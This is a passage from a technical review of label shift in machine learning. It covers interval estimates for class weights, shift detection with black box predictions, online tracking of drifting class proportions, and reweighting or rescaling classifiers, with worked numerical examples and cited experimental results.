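Li and colleagues use the largest threshold that any weights in the confidence region would give. If the region misses the true weights with probability δ, coverage is at least 90% minus δ. In the five-class simulation with samples of 50, coverage rose to 93.6%, but the average set grew from 1.61 to 1.85 labels. With samples of 100,000, coverage was 90.5% and the sets were almost as small as with the true weights. For the full region, they approximated the largest threshold by trying 1,000 random points, which could miss the true maximum, so the guarantee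 does not strictly apply to these figures. The largest threshold can be calculated exactly for the rectangle from the linear programs, which gave 93.9% coverage and sets of 1.87 labels with samples of 50.

Si and colleagues aim for a stricter guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). Weighted conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage on average over possible samples, whereas a PAC set must reach its stated coverage for nearly every sample a user might draw. They set the permitted failure rate so low that, with 95% probability, all 100 repetitions should reach the target. On a heart disease survey where the larger class fell from 94% of the source to 63.6% of the target, sets built as if the estimated weights were exact broke the guarantee, even with 42,000 cases in each sample. Sets built with intervals for the weights, computed by Gaussian elimination, met it on all five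 data sets, which included chest X-rays and news articles. These sets were usually smaller than those from a cruder method that also met the guarantee, but not when the shift was small and labelled data were limited.

### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

Exact intervals are conservative because each of the many entries gets its own allowance for error. The bootstrap gives approximate intervals instead. It resamples the data with replacement, repeats the estimate on each new sample, and uses the spread of the results as the interval. In simulations, *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019) found that more accurate classifiers gave shorter intervals. The shortest consistently came from maximum likelihood with bootstrapping and from a method equivalent to soft BBSE when there are two classes. Li and colleagues object that the bootstrap offers no exact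 guarantee for small samples and requires hundreds or thousands of repeated estimates, but they have not compared it with their own regions.

A Bayesian method instead starts with a prior distribution over the unknown quantities and updates it with the data. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* does this for BBSE, treating the target prevalences and the classifier's error rates as unknown. The resulting posterior distribution shows how plausible each set of prevalences is. Because the method never inverts the confusion matrix, it can't produce negative prevalences, and a nearly singular matrix just widens the posterior.

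The paper illustrates this with three classes and 500 cases in each sample. The classifier recognises class 1 in 96% of cases but can barely separate the other two. It predicts class 2 for 50% of class 2 cases and 48% of class 3 cases, and class 3 for 48% of class 2 cases and 50% of class 3 cases. Chance alone moves the difference between the two prediction shares by about 3 percentage points, and inverting the matrix multiplies that by 50. BBSE returned negative values. The Bayesian posterior was narrow for class 1 and for the sum of classes 2 and 3, but wide for each of those two separately. A user would learn from this that the data can't separate the two classes, which a single estimate would hide.

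In *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) use more of the classifier's output. Their two-class method, Precise Quantifier, sorts the predicted probabilities into bins and estimates how often positives and negatives fall into each bin, together with the target prevalence. The posterior therefore includes the uncertainty from both the labelled sample and the unlabelled target sample. They tested it on simulated data, product and film reviews, and virus sequences that may be resistant to HIV antibodies. Compared with existing methods, its intervals became more precise as the classifier improved and as the labelled sample grew relative to the target sample, while still containing the true prevalence often enough.

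They are precise partly because they estimate the prevalence among the sampled cases, not in the population those cases were drawn from. In the running example with known error rates, the 95% margin is 2.9 points for the 1,000 sampled patients and 3.8 points for the population. The 2019 simulation study concluded that separate intervals for the sample were not worth the extra effort. A hospital that wants to know how many of its current patients are ill needs the figure for the sample, while an epidemiologist tracking an outbreak needs the one for the population.

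Moreo, González and del Coz (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, extend the Bayesian approach to many classes without bins. Their method models the full vector of predicted probabilities with a smooth density for each class. If these densities are wrong, the posterior can be too narrow, so the method raises the likelihood to the power 1/T, which widens the posterior when T is above 1. T is chosen on held-out labelled data. On 42 data sets with 2 to 100 classes, the method was competitive with the best existing estimators and did well among Bayesian ones.

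## How is a shift detected, and how is it followed when it keeps moving?

Lipton and colleagues propose black box shift detection (BBSD) to test whether class proportions have changed before estimating the new ones. BBSD compares the distribution of the classifier's predictions on the source with the distribution on the target. If label shift holds and the confusion matrix is invertible, these distributions differ if and only if the class proportions differ.

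This follows from BBSE's equation, μ = C w. If no class has become more or less common, every weight is 1 and the target's prediction shares equal the source's. Conversely, if the prediction shares are equal, weights of 1 solve the equation, and if C is invertible, they are the only solution. If C is not invertible, BBSD can miss a large shift, as it would in the example of four classes in a ring.

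Two samples always differ a little by chance, so BBSD needs a two-sample test to check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. In the running example, the classifier flags 17% of the source and 24% of the target. With 1,000 cases on each side, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 percentage points. The 7-point gap is 3.9 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 10,000 comparisons. With 100 cases on each side, the same gap is 1.2 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large more than a fifth of the time.

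A test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect this shift 97% of the time with the larger samples but only 23% of the time with the smaller ones. An 80% chance of detection requires about 520 cases on each side. The shift is also harder to detect with a weak classifier. One that flags 30% of positives and 20% of negatives would flag 21% of the source and 22% of the target, a difference of half a standard error even with 1,000 cases on each side.

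### Why predictions are easier to test than inputs

A two-sample test on the inputs can also detect a change in class proportions, because under label shift the distribution of the inputs changes only if those proportions do. But such tests lose power when the data have many dimensions. Suppose each input has 784 independent features, as many as an MNIST digit has pixels, and the shift moves the average of one of them. A test that sums the squared differences in all 784 averages needs about 13 times as many cases as a test of that one feature, because the other 783 contribute only noise. We don't know in advance which feature to test, but a classifier trained to separate the classes has already learned which combinations of pixels depend on the class.

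Lipton and colleagues tested this on MNIST. They randomly split the data into training, validation and test sets of 20,000 images each, then removed a fraction of the fives from the training and validation sets. They trained a small neural network and compared its outputs on the validation and test sets using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When no fives were removed, false alarms occurred at the intended rate. When half were removed, BBSD detected the shift more often than a kernel test on the images, and nearly as often as an "oracle" test that compared the true labels, which are unavailable in practice.

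BBSD nearly tied with the oracle partly because MNIST is easy, and an accurate classifier's predictions are almost the same as the labels. BBSD was weaker when the network was trained for only one pass through the data instead of five.

### Interpreting the result

BBSD can also detect changes that are not label shift. A fixed classifier gives the same distribution of predictions whenever the inputs have the same distribution. A real change in the predictions therefore proves that the input distribution has changed, but not that the class proportions have. For example, a new scanner that caused more false alarms would raise the flag rate even if the class proportions stayed the same. Finding out whether a detected change is label shift takes further checks.

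Unchanged predictions are even weaker evidence. Suppose prevalence doubles to 20%, but many of the new patients have a variant of the disease that the classifier often misses, so it catches 45% of positives instead of 80%. It then flags 0.20 × 0.45 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 17%, the same share as before. The flag rate would not reveal this shift, however much data were collected. And if the relation between inputs and labels changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same, even a perfect test of the inputs would not detect the change. *MAGDiff* (2023), which applies similar tests to a network's internal activations, notes that BBSD tends to work well under covariate shift but has no theoretical guarantee there.

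A detected change may also be harmless. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, on monitoring chest X-ray classifiers, distinguishes between changes that a test can detect, changes that affect the information the classifier uses, and changes that worsen a particular measure of performance. Even when a classifier's outputs are stable, its calibration or accuracy for a subgroup of patients can deteriorate.

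### How well it works for other kinds of shift

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared BBSD with other detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They created shifts by removing images of one class, adding noise, rotating, moving and enlarging images, and making adversarial changes (small alterations designed to fool a classifier). They also combined some of these. Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images, and the target samples ranged from 10 to 10,000 images.

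Each detector first reduces an image to fewer numbers and then runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate. For predicted probabilities, Rabanser and colleagues ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for each of the ten classes and raised an alarm if any p-value fell below 0.5%. This Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%. They also tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses images, and a domain classifier, trained to tell source images from target images. The table gives the share of shifts each method detected.

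| What the test compares | 100 target images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Top predictions | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, tested one by one | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, kernel test | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Predicted probabilities worked best overall, and they require no extra computation if the classifier is already in use. Top predictions did much worse because they don't show changes in confidence. For example, the classifier may still label a blurred 7 as a 7, but with a probability of 60% instead of 99%.

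Label shift was among the hardest shifts to detect, even though it is the one case in which BBSD has a guarantee. When Rabanser and colleagues removed images of one class, the test on predicted probabilities detected the shift in 7% of runs with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. At the same sample sizes, it detected large rotations and other large image changes in 70%, 97% and 100% of runs. The figures for label shift are low mostly because some of the shifts were so small. Removing a tenth of one class lowers its share from about 10% to 9.1%, a drop of less than one standard error in a sample of 1,000. The figures for single types of shift are also rough, since each seems to be based on about 30 runs.

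Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. On COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects on a turntable, the source data showed each object from one side and the target data from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier remained accurate. The tests even detected a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, where the sixes have slightly different shapes.

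Later work confirms part of this ranking and revises part of it. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and kernel results of *Failing Loudly* with an average error of 3 to 5 percentage points, but did not rerun BBSD. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared three deep-learning detectors. BBSD and domain classifiers both detected real shifts in retinal photographs, while kernel tests were less accurate, according to a summary of that study in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024).

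Roschewitz and colleagues then tested BBSD on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, repeating each test 200 times, and found shifts that it mostly misses. BBSD was the best detector of changes in prevalence, but it detected fewer than 5% of shifts in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. In samples of 250 mammography exams, it detected 25% of shifts in the mix of scanners, while kernel tests on image features from trained networks detected at least 80%. The best features came from networks trained without labels, because such training doesn't reward discarding details that are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

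The two sets of results are compatible. Noise and rotation make a digit harder to recognise, which changes the classifier's outputs, but a patient's sex may hardly affect the output of a pneumonia classifier. Feature-based tests were weaker on prevalence shifts, detecting fewer than half of them with 1,000 images. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore combined BBSD with a kernel test on features. With 1,000 images, the combination detected nearly every type of shift more than 80% of the time.

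### When the proportions keep changing

A single test suits a one-time change, such as moving a classifier to another hospital. But in a clinic open year-round, prevalence may rise and fall continually. Testing every week at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms a year on average, even if nothing changed.

Whether a gradual shift is detected also depends on the reference sample. Pullu and colleagues distinguish a fixed reference sample from a moving one, which compares each period with the one just before it. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients a day, and prevalence rises by 0.2 percentage points a day, from 10% to 20% over 50 days. The flag rate of the running example's classifier would rise by about 1 percentage point from one week to the next, less than half a standard error, so a weekly comparison would usually miss the change. But the last week's flag rate would be more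 than three standard errors above that of a fixed source sample of 1,000 patients.

For estimation, the difficulty is how far back to look. Lipton and colleagues describe the trade-off for BBSE on a trailing window, meaning the most recent stretch of data. A longer window contains more cases, which reduces the noise, but the estimate is less fresh. In the same clinic, with known error rates, the errors in today's estimated prevalence are roughly these, in percentage points:

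| Window | Standard error | Error from old data | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6.1 | 0 | 6.1 |
| 1 week | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 weeks | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 4 weeks | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

The best window is about 13 days, or about 57 days if prevalence rose ten times more slowly. But choosing the window this way requires knowing the speed of the drift, which is part of what we are trying to find out.

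### Learning from one case at a time

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, treat the problem as online learning, in which an algorithm updates after each new case. They apply BBSE to single cases. In the running example, a flagged patient gives an estimated prevalence of 129% and an unflagged patient gives −14%. Neither is a possible prevalence, but the estimates average 20% over the whole target.

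Their simplest method, Follow The History, averages all the single-case estimates so far. A variant averages only the last w of them. Both then adjust the classifier's probabilities to the estimated class proportions, as in the E step of EM, and predict the most probable class.

The third method, online gradient descent, changes the proportions used in this correction so as to reduce the classifier's errors. Wu and colleagues can estimate the error rate without target labels because, under label shift, only the mix of classes changes. A classifier that misses 20% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives makes errors on 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10%, or 12%, of patients when prevalence is 20%. If p_t is the current list of proportions and q̂_t the estimate from the latest case, the update is

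p_{t+1} = Proj[ p_t − η ∇ℓ(p_t; q̂_t) ]

Here ℓ is the estimated error rate, ∇ℓ is the direction in which it rises fastest, and η is the step size. Proj replaces the result with the nearest list of proportions that are non-negative and add up to 1.

Wu and colleagues measure success by regret, the difference between a method's average error rate and that of the best fixed correction chosen with hindsight. They prove regret shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T cases for both Follow The History and gradient descent. The proof for gradient descent assumes the error rate is a convex function of the proportions, which they found only approximately true. The main proof for Follow The History assumes the true proportions are the best ones to use in the correction.

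They tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 cases. The mix of images shifted between 55% dogs and 55% cats, either gradually or by switching back and forth at regular intervals. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Method | Gradual | Switch every 100 | Every 1,000 | Every 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.63 | 11.63 | 11.62 | 11.63 |
| Best fixed correction | 10.24 | 10.25 | 10.24 | 10.24 |
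| Follow The History | 10.36 | 10.27 | 10.25 | 10.33 |
| Window of 100 | 10.19 | 12.15 | 8.85 | 8.46 |
| Window of 1,000 | 9.52 | 10.25 | 11.16 | 7.84 |
| Window of 10,000 | 9.53 | 10.26 | 10.26 | 10.83 |
| Gradient descent | 9.75 | 10.24 | 10.21 | 10.05 |

A well-chosen window gives the lowest error, but a window as long as the interval between switches does worse than the best fixed correction. Just after a switch to cats, such a window contains only cases from the dog period, so the correction favours the wrong animal. With switches every 100 cases, a window of that length gives a higher error than no correction. Gradient descent never does badly in these tests, but its gains are often small.

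Wu and colleagues also tested the methods on a natural shift, the changing mix of topics among 58,437 computer science papers in order of submission. A window of 100 papers was far too short for 23 topics and raised the error from 27.2% to 30.1%. Gradient descent had an error of 25.5% and Follow The History 25.6%, about the same as the best fixed correction, so most of the benefit on these papers came from correcting for a lasting difference between the training years and the later ones, not from following the drift.

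### Keeping up with a moving target

Matching the best fixed correction is a modest goal when the proportions keep changing. In *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use *dynamic* regret, which compares the method with the best model for each round (one small batch of new cases). They also criticise Wu and colleagues' convexity assumption as hard to satisfy.

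Bai and colleagues keep training the model rather than reweighting its outputs. In each round, BBSE estimates the current class proportions from the new batch. The model then takes a gradient step to reduce its loss on the labelled source cases, reweighted to match those proportions. The step size plays much the same role here as the window length. Larger steps follow fast drift more closely but also pick up more noise. The right size isn't known in advance, so their algorithm, ATLAS, trains several copies of the model with different step sizes (nine for 10,000 rounds). It averages their parameters, giving more weight to copies with a lower estimated loss so far.

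Let V be the total amount by which the class proportions move over T rounds, counting every rise and fall. Bai and colleagues prove that the total dynamic regret of ATLAS grows no faster than V^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to a constant, unless the proportions hardly change. The window trade-off explains this rate. Averaging over w rounds leaves noise proportional to 1/√w, and under steady drift the old data add an error proportional to wV/T. These two errors balance when w is (T/V)^(2/3), which gives an error of (V/T)^(1/3) per round, or V^(1/3) T^(2/3) in total. No method can achieve a better rate in the worst case. The average regret per round approaches zero as T grows if V grows more slowly than T, but not if the proportions keep jumping by the same amount every round.

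ATLAS does not need to know V, but its guarantee assumes that the loss is convex in the model's parameters. This is true of the logistic regression used in the experiments but not of a full neural network. On artificial data with fast, irregular changes, ATLAS had an error rate of 4.0%, compared with 5.5% for a single step size, 6.6% for Follow The History and 7.8% for the unadapted model. With slow, steady changes, Follow The History did best, with 4.7% against 5.4% for ATLAS. A variant, ATLAS-ADA, uses past data to predict the next class proportions, which helped in most cases, such as when the shift was periodic. Both versions also outperformed the other methods on a real task, using phone sensors to recognise how people were moving.

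Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, achieve the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, without assuming convexity in the model. They track only the class proportions and leave the classifier fixed, so it can be of any kind, including a random forest, which ATLAS can't train. Each round gives a noisy soft BBSE estimate. An online regression algorithm, FLH-FTL, combines running averages of these estimates so that it effectively uses long stretches of data when the proportions are steady and short ones when they change. The method then uses the resulting proportions to reweight the classifier's probabilities, as in Wu and colleagues' methods. The theory treats the confusion matrix as known, which it justifies by assuming that the number of rounds grows no faster than the square root of the number of labelled cases.

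Baby and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds with 10 cases each. On CIFAR-10 with fast, irregular changes, the error rate was 16% without correction, 13% for ATLAS, 11% for Follow The History and 10% for FLH-FTL. ATLAS did worse than Follow The History, although Bai and colleagues had found the opposite on the same kind of shift. The results probably differ because Baby and colleagues set aside less of the labelled data that ATLAS needs for retraining. With more of this data, the competing methods' error rates fell, while FLH-FTL's stayed about the same.

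FLH-FTL's advantage also depends on the type of drift. Under the irregular changes, its squared error in the class proportions was 0.17, compared with 0.27 for Follow The History. Under a smooth, wave-like shift, these errors were 0.13 and 0.14, and both methods had a classification error rate of 11%. Correcting with the true proportions would have reduced the error rate to about 5% or 6% under either type of drift, so both methods missed much of the possible improvement.

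These algorithms all start from BBSE, but maximum likelihood can also track a shift in streaming data. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) adds a prior distribution over the class proportions and updates the estimates with an online form of EM as new data arrive. Methods for a single batch remain more common, according to *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026).

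## How are the estimated weights used to correct a classifier or its measured accuracy?

A practitioner can use the estimated weights to retrain the classifier on reweighted source data, rescale the existing classifier's probabilities, or recalculate its accuracy on the target. In the running example, where prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, the weights are 0.889 for negatives and 2 for positives.

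### Retraining on weighted data

Ordinary training looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss on the source cases. Weighted training multiplies each case's loss by the weight of its class:

(1/n) Σ_i w(y_i) ℓ(y_i, h(x_i))

Under label shift, this average estimates the loss on the target. In the running example, a mistake on a positive now counts 2.25 times as much as the same mistake on a negative.

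The algorithm of Lipton and colleagues uses the estimated weights to train a second classifier. One of the safeguards described earlier replaces negative weights with zero. Training then ignores examples from any class whose weight was replaced, so the second classifier may misclassify the few examples of that class in the target data.

Weighting also makes training noisier, even when the weights are exactly right, because a few cases have a large influence. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues' bound on the retrained classifier's loss depends on the average weight of a target case, Σ_y p_t(y) w(y). Dividing the number of labelled cases by this average gives roughly the effective sample size. The average is 1.11 in the running example, so 1,000 weighted cases are equivalent to about 900 unweighted ones. In the pneumonia clinic, if the true rate rose from 0.1% to 5%, the average would be 3.4, and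 1,000 weighted cases would be equivalent to about 290.

### Rescaling the probabilities

The alternative leaves the classifier alone and changes its output. Bayes' rule gives

p_t(y|x) = w(y) p_s(y|x) × p_s(x) / p_t(x)

The last factor is the same for every class, so we don't need to know it. We multiply each predicted probability by its class weight and divide by the sum of these products over all classes. This is one more E step of EM, using the final estimate.

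Suppose the classifier gives a patient a 40% chance of being positive. Multiplying each class's probability by its weight gives 2 × 0.40 = 0.80 for positive and 0.889 × 0.60 = 0.533 for negative. These sum to 1.333, so the corrected chance of being positive is 0.80 / 1.333, or 60%, and the most likely diagnosis changes from negative to positive. With two classes, this rescaling is equivalent to moving the decision threshold on the original probability, here from 50% to 31%.

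If the weights are right and the classifier has canonical calibration on the source, the rescaled probabilities are calibrated on the target. They are not necessarily the best possible predictions, because rescaling does not recover differences between inputs that the classifier missed.

### Estimating accuracy on the target

The same weights turn accuracy on held-out source data into an estimate of accuracy on the target. Let h(x,y) be 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. The identity behind weighted training then gives

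target accuracy = Σ_y w(y) × (share of source cases that belong to class y and are classified correctly)

In the running example, the confusion matrix entries for correct predictions are 0.81 for negatives and 0.08 for positives, so accuracy on the source is 89%. Multiplying each entry by its class weight gives the accuracy on the target, 0.889 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.08, or 88%. Accuracy falls because the classifier correctly labels 90% of negatives but only 80% of positives, and positives are more common in the target.

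The accuracy estimate can be much more precise than the prevalence estimate it depends on. If the estimated prevalence is wrong by 4 percentage points, the estimated accuracy is wrong by only 0.4 points, because the two classes' accuracies differ by 10 points. The same shift lowers overall accuracy but raises the share of flagged patients who are truly positive from 47% to 67%.

One can also predict accuracy from the classifier's confidence. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) defines the general task as predicting what fraction of a set of unlabelled cases a classifier will get right. If the classifier's probabilities are calibrated on the target, the predicted accuracy is the average probability of the predicted class. After rescaling, a flagged case has a 67% probability of being positive and an unflagged case has a 95% probability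 of being negative. With 24% of cases flagged, the predicted accuracy is 0.24 × 0.667 + 0.76 × 0.947, which is again 88%. The probabilities before rescaling would have given 85.5%.

### How much accuracy the corrections gain

Lipton and colleagues tested retraining on CIFAR-10 with a small neural network, trained for 10 epochs (passes through the data). They varied the share of one class from 0% to 100%, and also drew Dirichlet shifts with alpha from 0.001 to 1,000. They report that the retrained classifier predicted better than an unweighted one. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues retrained a larger network with RLLS weights, and report accuracy up to 20% higher than with other methods when both the shift and the target sample were large.

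Accuracy can be misleadingly high when the target shift is large. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues point out that such a shift makes the task easier, because always guessing the most common class is then often right. They therefore also averaged an accuracy score over the classes, so that rare classes counted as much as common ones. At an alpha of 0.01, the unweighted classifier and the one retrained with BBSE weights had high accuracy but scored rather low on this measure compared with RLLS.

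Alexandari and colleagues tested rescaling. The table gives the median gain over the original model's predictions, in percentage points, with their largest samples for each data set.

| Data and shift | EM, uncalibrated | EM, BCTS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, alpha 0.1 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, alpha 1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, alpha 10 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, one class at 90% | 15.9 | 17.4 |
| Retina, 50% healthy | 2.2 | 4.6 |
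| Retina, 90% healthy | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-100, alpha 0.1 | 14.2 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-100, alpha 10 | 11.9 | 21.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the gain in accuracy depends mainly on the size of the shift, and is less than one point when the shift is mild. Calibration improves accuracy less than it improves the weights. At alpha 0.1, BCTS reduced the squared error of the weights by a factor of 36 but added only half a point of accuracy, because most images are clear enough that a moderate error in the weights doesn't change the prediction.

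The CIFAR-100 gains are harder to interpret. The baseline is the original model without adaptation, as for the other data sets, yet the gain stays near 21 points when the shift is mild. Better calibration alone can't explain this, because temperature scaling gives almost the same gain (20.9 points) and never changes which class ranks first. With no shift, temperature scaling followed by EM should leave practically every prediction unchanged. The gain under mild shift therefore probably has some other cause, and it would be unwise to expect a similar gain in practice.

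### Why weighting fades in long training

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues warned that weighting might not change a network that fits its training data perfectly. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* by training networks to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but by the end they had no clear effect. For each weighting, they also took a majority vote among networks trained from nine random starting points. On a typical test image, 82% of the weightings predicted the same class. Among networks with the same class weights but different starting points, 78% agreed.

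When Byrd and Lipton used weights to correct for label shift across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the benefit again appeared early and then wore off. This limits what one can conclude from Lipton and colleagues' results, because they trained for 10 epochs, which is early. Byrd and Lipton found that some networks took up to 200 epochs to converge in test accuracy. BERT, a language model that people usually fine-tune for 3 or 4 epochs, needed over 100 before the effect of extreme weights settled.

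The explanation starts from the fact that a large network can classify every training case correctly. Once it does, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its outputs. Let s be this scale and m the case's margin, meaning how far it lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. For confident predictions, cross-entropy, the usual training loss, shrinks like exp(−sm), so a case with weight w contributes about

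w exp(−sm) = exp( −s (m − ln(w)/s) )

Weighting a case by w has the same effect as moving it closer to the boundary by ln(w)/s. For a weight of 2.25, that distance is 0.81 when s is 1 but only 0.008 when s is 100. As s grows, the boundary comes to depend only on the positions of the nearest cases. For linear classifiers, it approaches the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical account of this effect that also covers some non-linear networks.

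Perhaps the weights made no difference because a picture of a cat should be labelled "cat" however common cats are, so the best classifier had not changed. Byrd and Lipton tested this by flipping 5% of the training labels, so that no classifier could be perfect on new data. The network still fitted the training set, and the weights still had little effect.

### What restores the effect

L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters, restores part of the importance weights' effect because it stops the parameters' scale from growing. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not limit that scale and did not help. The importance weights also kept some influence in a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why. They object to relying on L2 because the size of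 the correction then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty as well as on the importance weights.

Removing training cases from one class did change the predictions, so they suggest subsampling as an alternative when there is plenty of data.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the fading effect of the weights to the loss function rather than the size of the network. They replace the exponential tail of cross-entropy with a polynomial one, so that a well-classified case with weight w and margin m contributes about w/(sm)^a for some constant a. The scale s then changes every case's loss by the same factor, so the cases keep their relative importance. They trained networks on cats and dogs in a ratio of 10 to 1 until the networks fitted every training image, then tested them on equal numbers of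 each. Weighting gave significantly better results with the new loss than with cross-entropy. The largest advantage on either of their two data sets was 9 percentage points.

The weights that BBSE estimates, even if exact, are not always the best ones to train with. In theory, for a version of the new loss with a = 1 and a simplified linear problem, the best weight for the rare class is about the cube of the usual importance weight ratio, so a ratio of 10 to 1 gives a weight of 1,000 instead of 10. The cat and dog experiment used a weight of about 32, the largest that still allowed stable training.

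Wang and colleagues also used early stopping, keeping the version of each network that had the highest weighted accuracy on held-out data, and this improved the results of weighting with both losses. Their method partly answers Byrd and Lipton's question of how to choose a stopping time, because estimating weighted accuracy requires no target labels.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weighting helps early in training. They trained a network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, a network learns a distinction between classes faster when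 the classes have more examples. Weighting evens out these speeds, but the model eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights.

Another option is to retrain only the network's last layer, which often has about as many parameters as there are training cases. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) finds that weighting still helps here when the layer is too small to fit the data perfectly. The best weights depend on the ratio of parameters to cases, and they give a lower error on the worst-classified class than subsampling does, especially when data are limited.

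### Retraining or rescaling

For a large neural network, rescaling is usually a better first choice than retraining. It takes almost no computation, can be repeated whenever the proportions change, and has an effect that doesn't depend on when training stopped. It can also help a network that fits its training data perfectly, because such a network is still uncertain about some new cases, and rescaling can change those predictions. Alexandari and colleagues decided against retraining because of the computation it requires and Byrd and Lipton's findings, so their experiments do not compare the two methods directly.

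Retraining with the weights has an advantage over rescaling the predicted probabilities when the model is too simple to fit every class well. With two classes, rescaling moves the threshold but never changes which of two patients has the higher predicted probability of being ill. Retraining can change that order, because it can make a simple model more accurate on common cases and less accurate on cases that have become rare. It also doesn't require calibrated probabilities.

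Training with the estimated weights and then rescaling the model's probabilities is risky. If the weighted training has fully worked, the probabilities already reflect the target proportions, and rescaling would correct them twice. If the effect of the weights has partly faded, the remaining correction is unknown. It is safer to calibrate the retrained model on weighted held-out data.

### When correction does harm

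Correcting a good classifier can make it worse if nothing has shifted. Suppose prevalence is still 10%, and a hospital estimates it from the predictions of a classifier with known error rates on 100 target patients. About one time in 20, chance will produce an estimate of 20% or more. The hospital would then diagnose patients with a 40% chance of being positive as positive, and misdiagnose 60% of them instead of 40%.

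Larger samples reduce this risk, as does shrinking the weights towards 1, which is what RLLS does. Lipton and colleagues also recommend collecting equal numbers of each class in the source data when possible, because this avoids very large weights when the target proportions are unknown.

Rescaling uncalibrated probabilities can cause errors even when the weights are exactly right. Suppose the classifier assigns a 40% probability of disease to a group of patients of whom only 15% were positive in the source data. At the new prevalence, 28% of them are positive, so "negative" is still the better diagnosis. Rescaling turns the 40% into 60% and reverses a correct decision. BBSE can therefore estimate the weights well from a poorly calibrated classifier, but using them to rescale that classifier's probabilities can still cause errors. Alexandari and colleagues noticed that rescaling uncalibrated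 predictions with BBSE or RLLS weights sometimes lowered accuracy, and left those results out to avoid suggesting that the methods themselves were harmful.

Miscalibration is most harmful when it also distorts the weights. This happened on the retinal photographs when, after temperature scaling, EM used source prevalences computed from label counts.

Before deploying a correction, one can compare the old and new classifiers' reweighted accuracy on held-out source data. This comparison uses the true source labels, so it would reveal the reversed decisions in the example above, but it would miss errors in the weights because it uses the same weights as the correction.

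### Correcting only after a positive test

For settings where class proportions change only occasionally, Lipton and colleagues propose testing for a shift and correcting the classifier only if one has probably occurred. This prevents most unnecessary corrections, but it works less well for small samples than it might seem.

Suppose the hospital again has 100 target patients and knows that the source flag rate is 17%. A test with a 5% false alarm rate requires at least 25 flags to conclude that the rate has risen. If prevalence has doubled to 20%, the classifier flags 24 patients on average, so the test detects the change only about 45% of the time. The samples in which it detects the change have unusually many flags, so their prevalence estimates average about 25%. The hospital therefore either ignores a real shift or, on average, overcorrects for it. If nothing has shifted, the samples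 that cause false alarms are the ones with the most misleading estimates.

With 1,000 patients, the test detects the same shift almost every time, but it is also less necessary because an unneeded correction would typically move the estimated prevalence by less than 2 points. An estimate of 12% instead of 10% lowers the decision threshold from 50% to 45%, which affects only patients whose predicted probability was between those values. Shrinking the weights avoids the sudden switch between no correction and a full one. Neither testing nor shrinking protects against a change that isn't label shift.

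## What do the methods report when the drift is not label shift?

BBSE and MLLS return class proportions whatever kind of drift has occurred, and wrong proportions can look perfectly plausible. Take the running example, with a source prevalence of 10% and a classifier that flags 24% of the target, and suppose the flag is all anyone knows about each patient. Two different targets then fit the data exactly:

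| Share of target patients | Under label shift | Under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, positive | 16.0% | 11.3% |
| Flagged, negative | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Not flagged, positive | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| Not flagged, negative | 72.0% | 74.2% |
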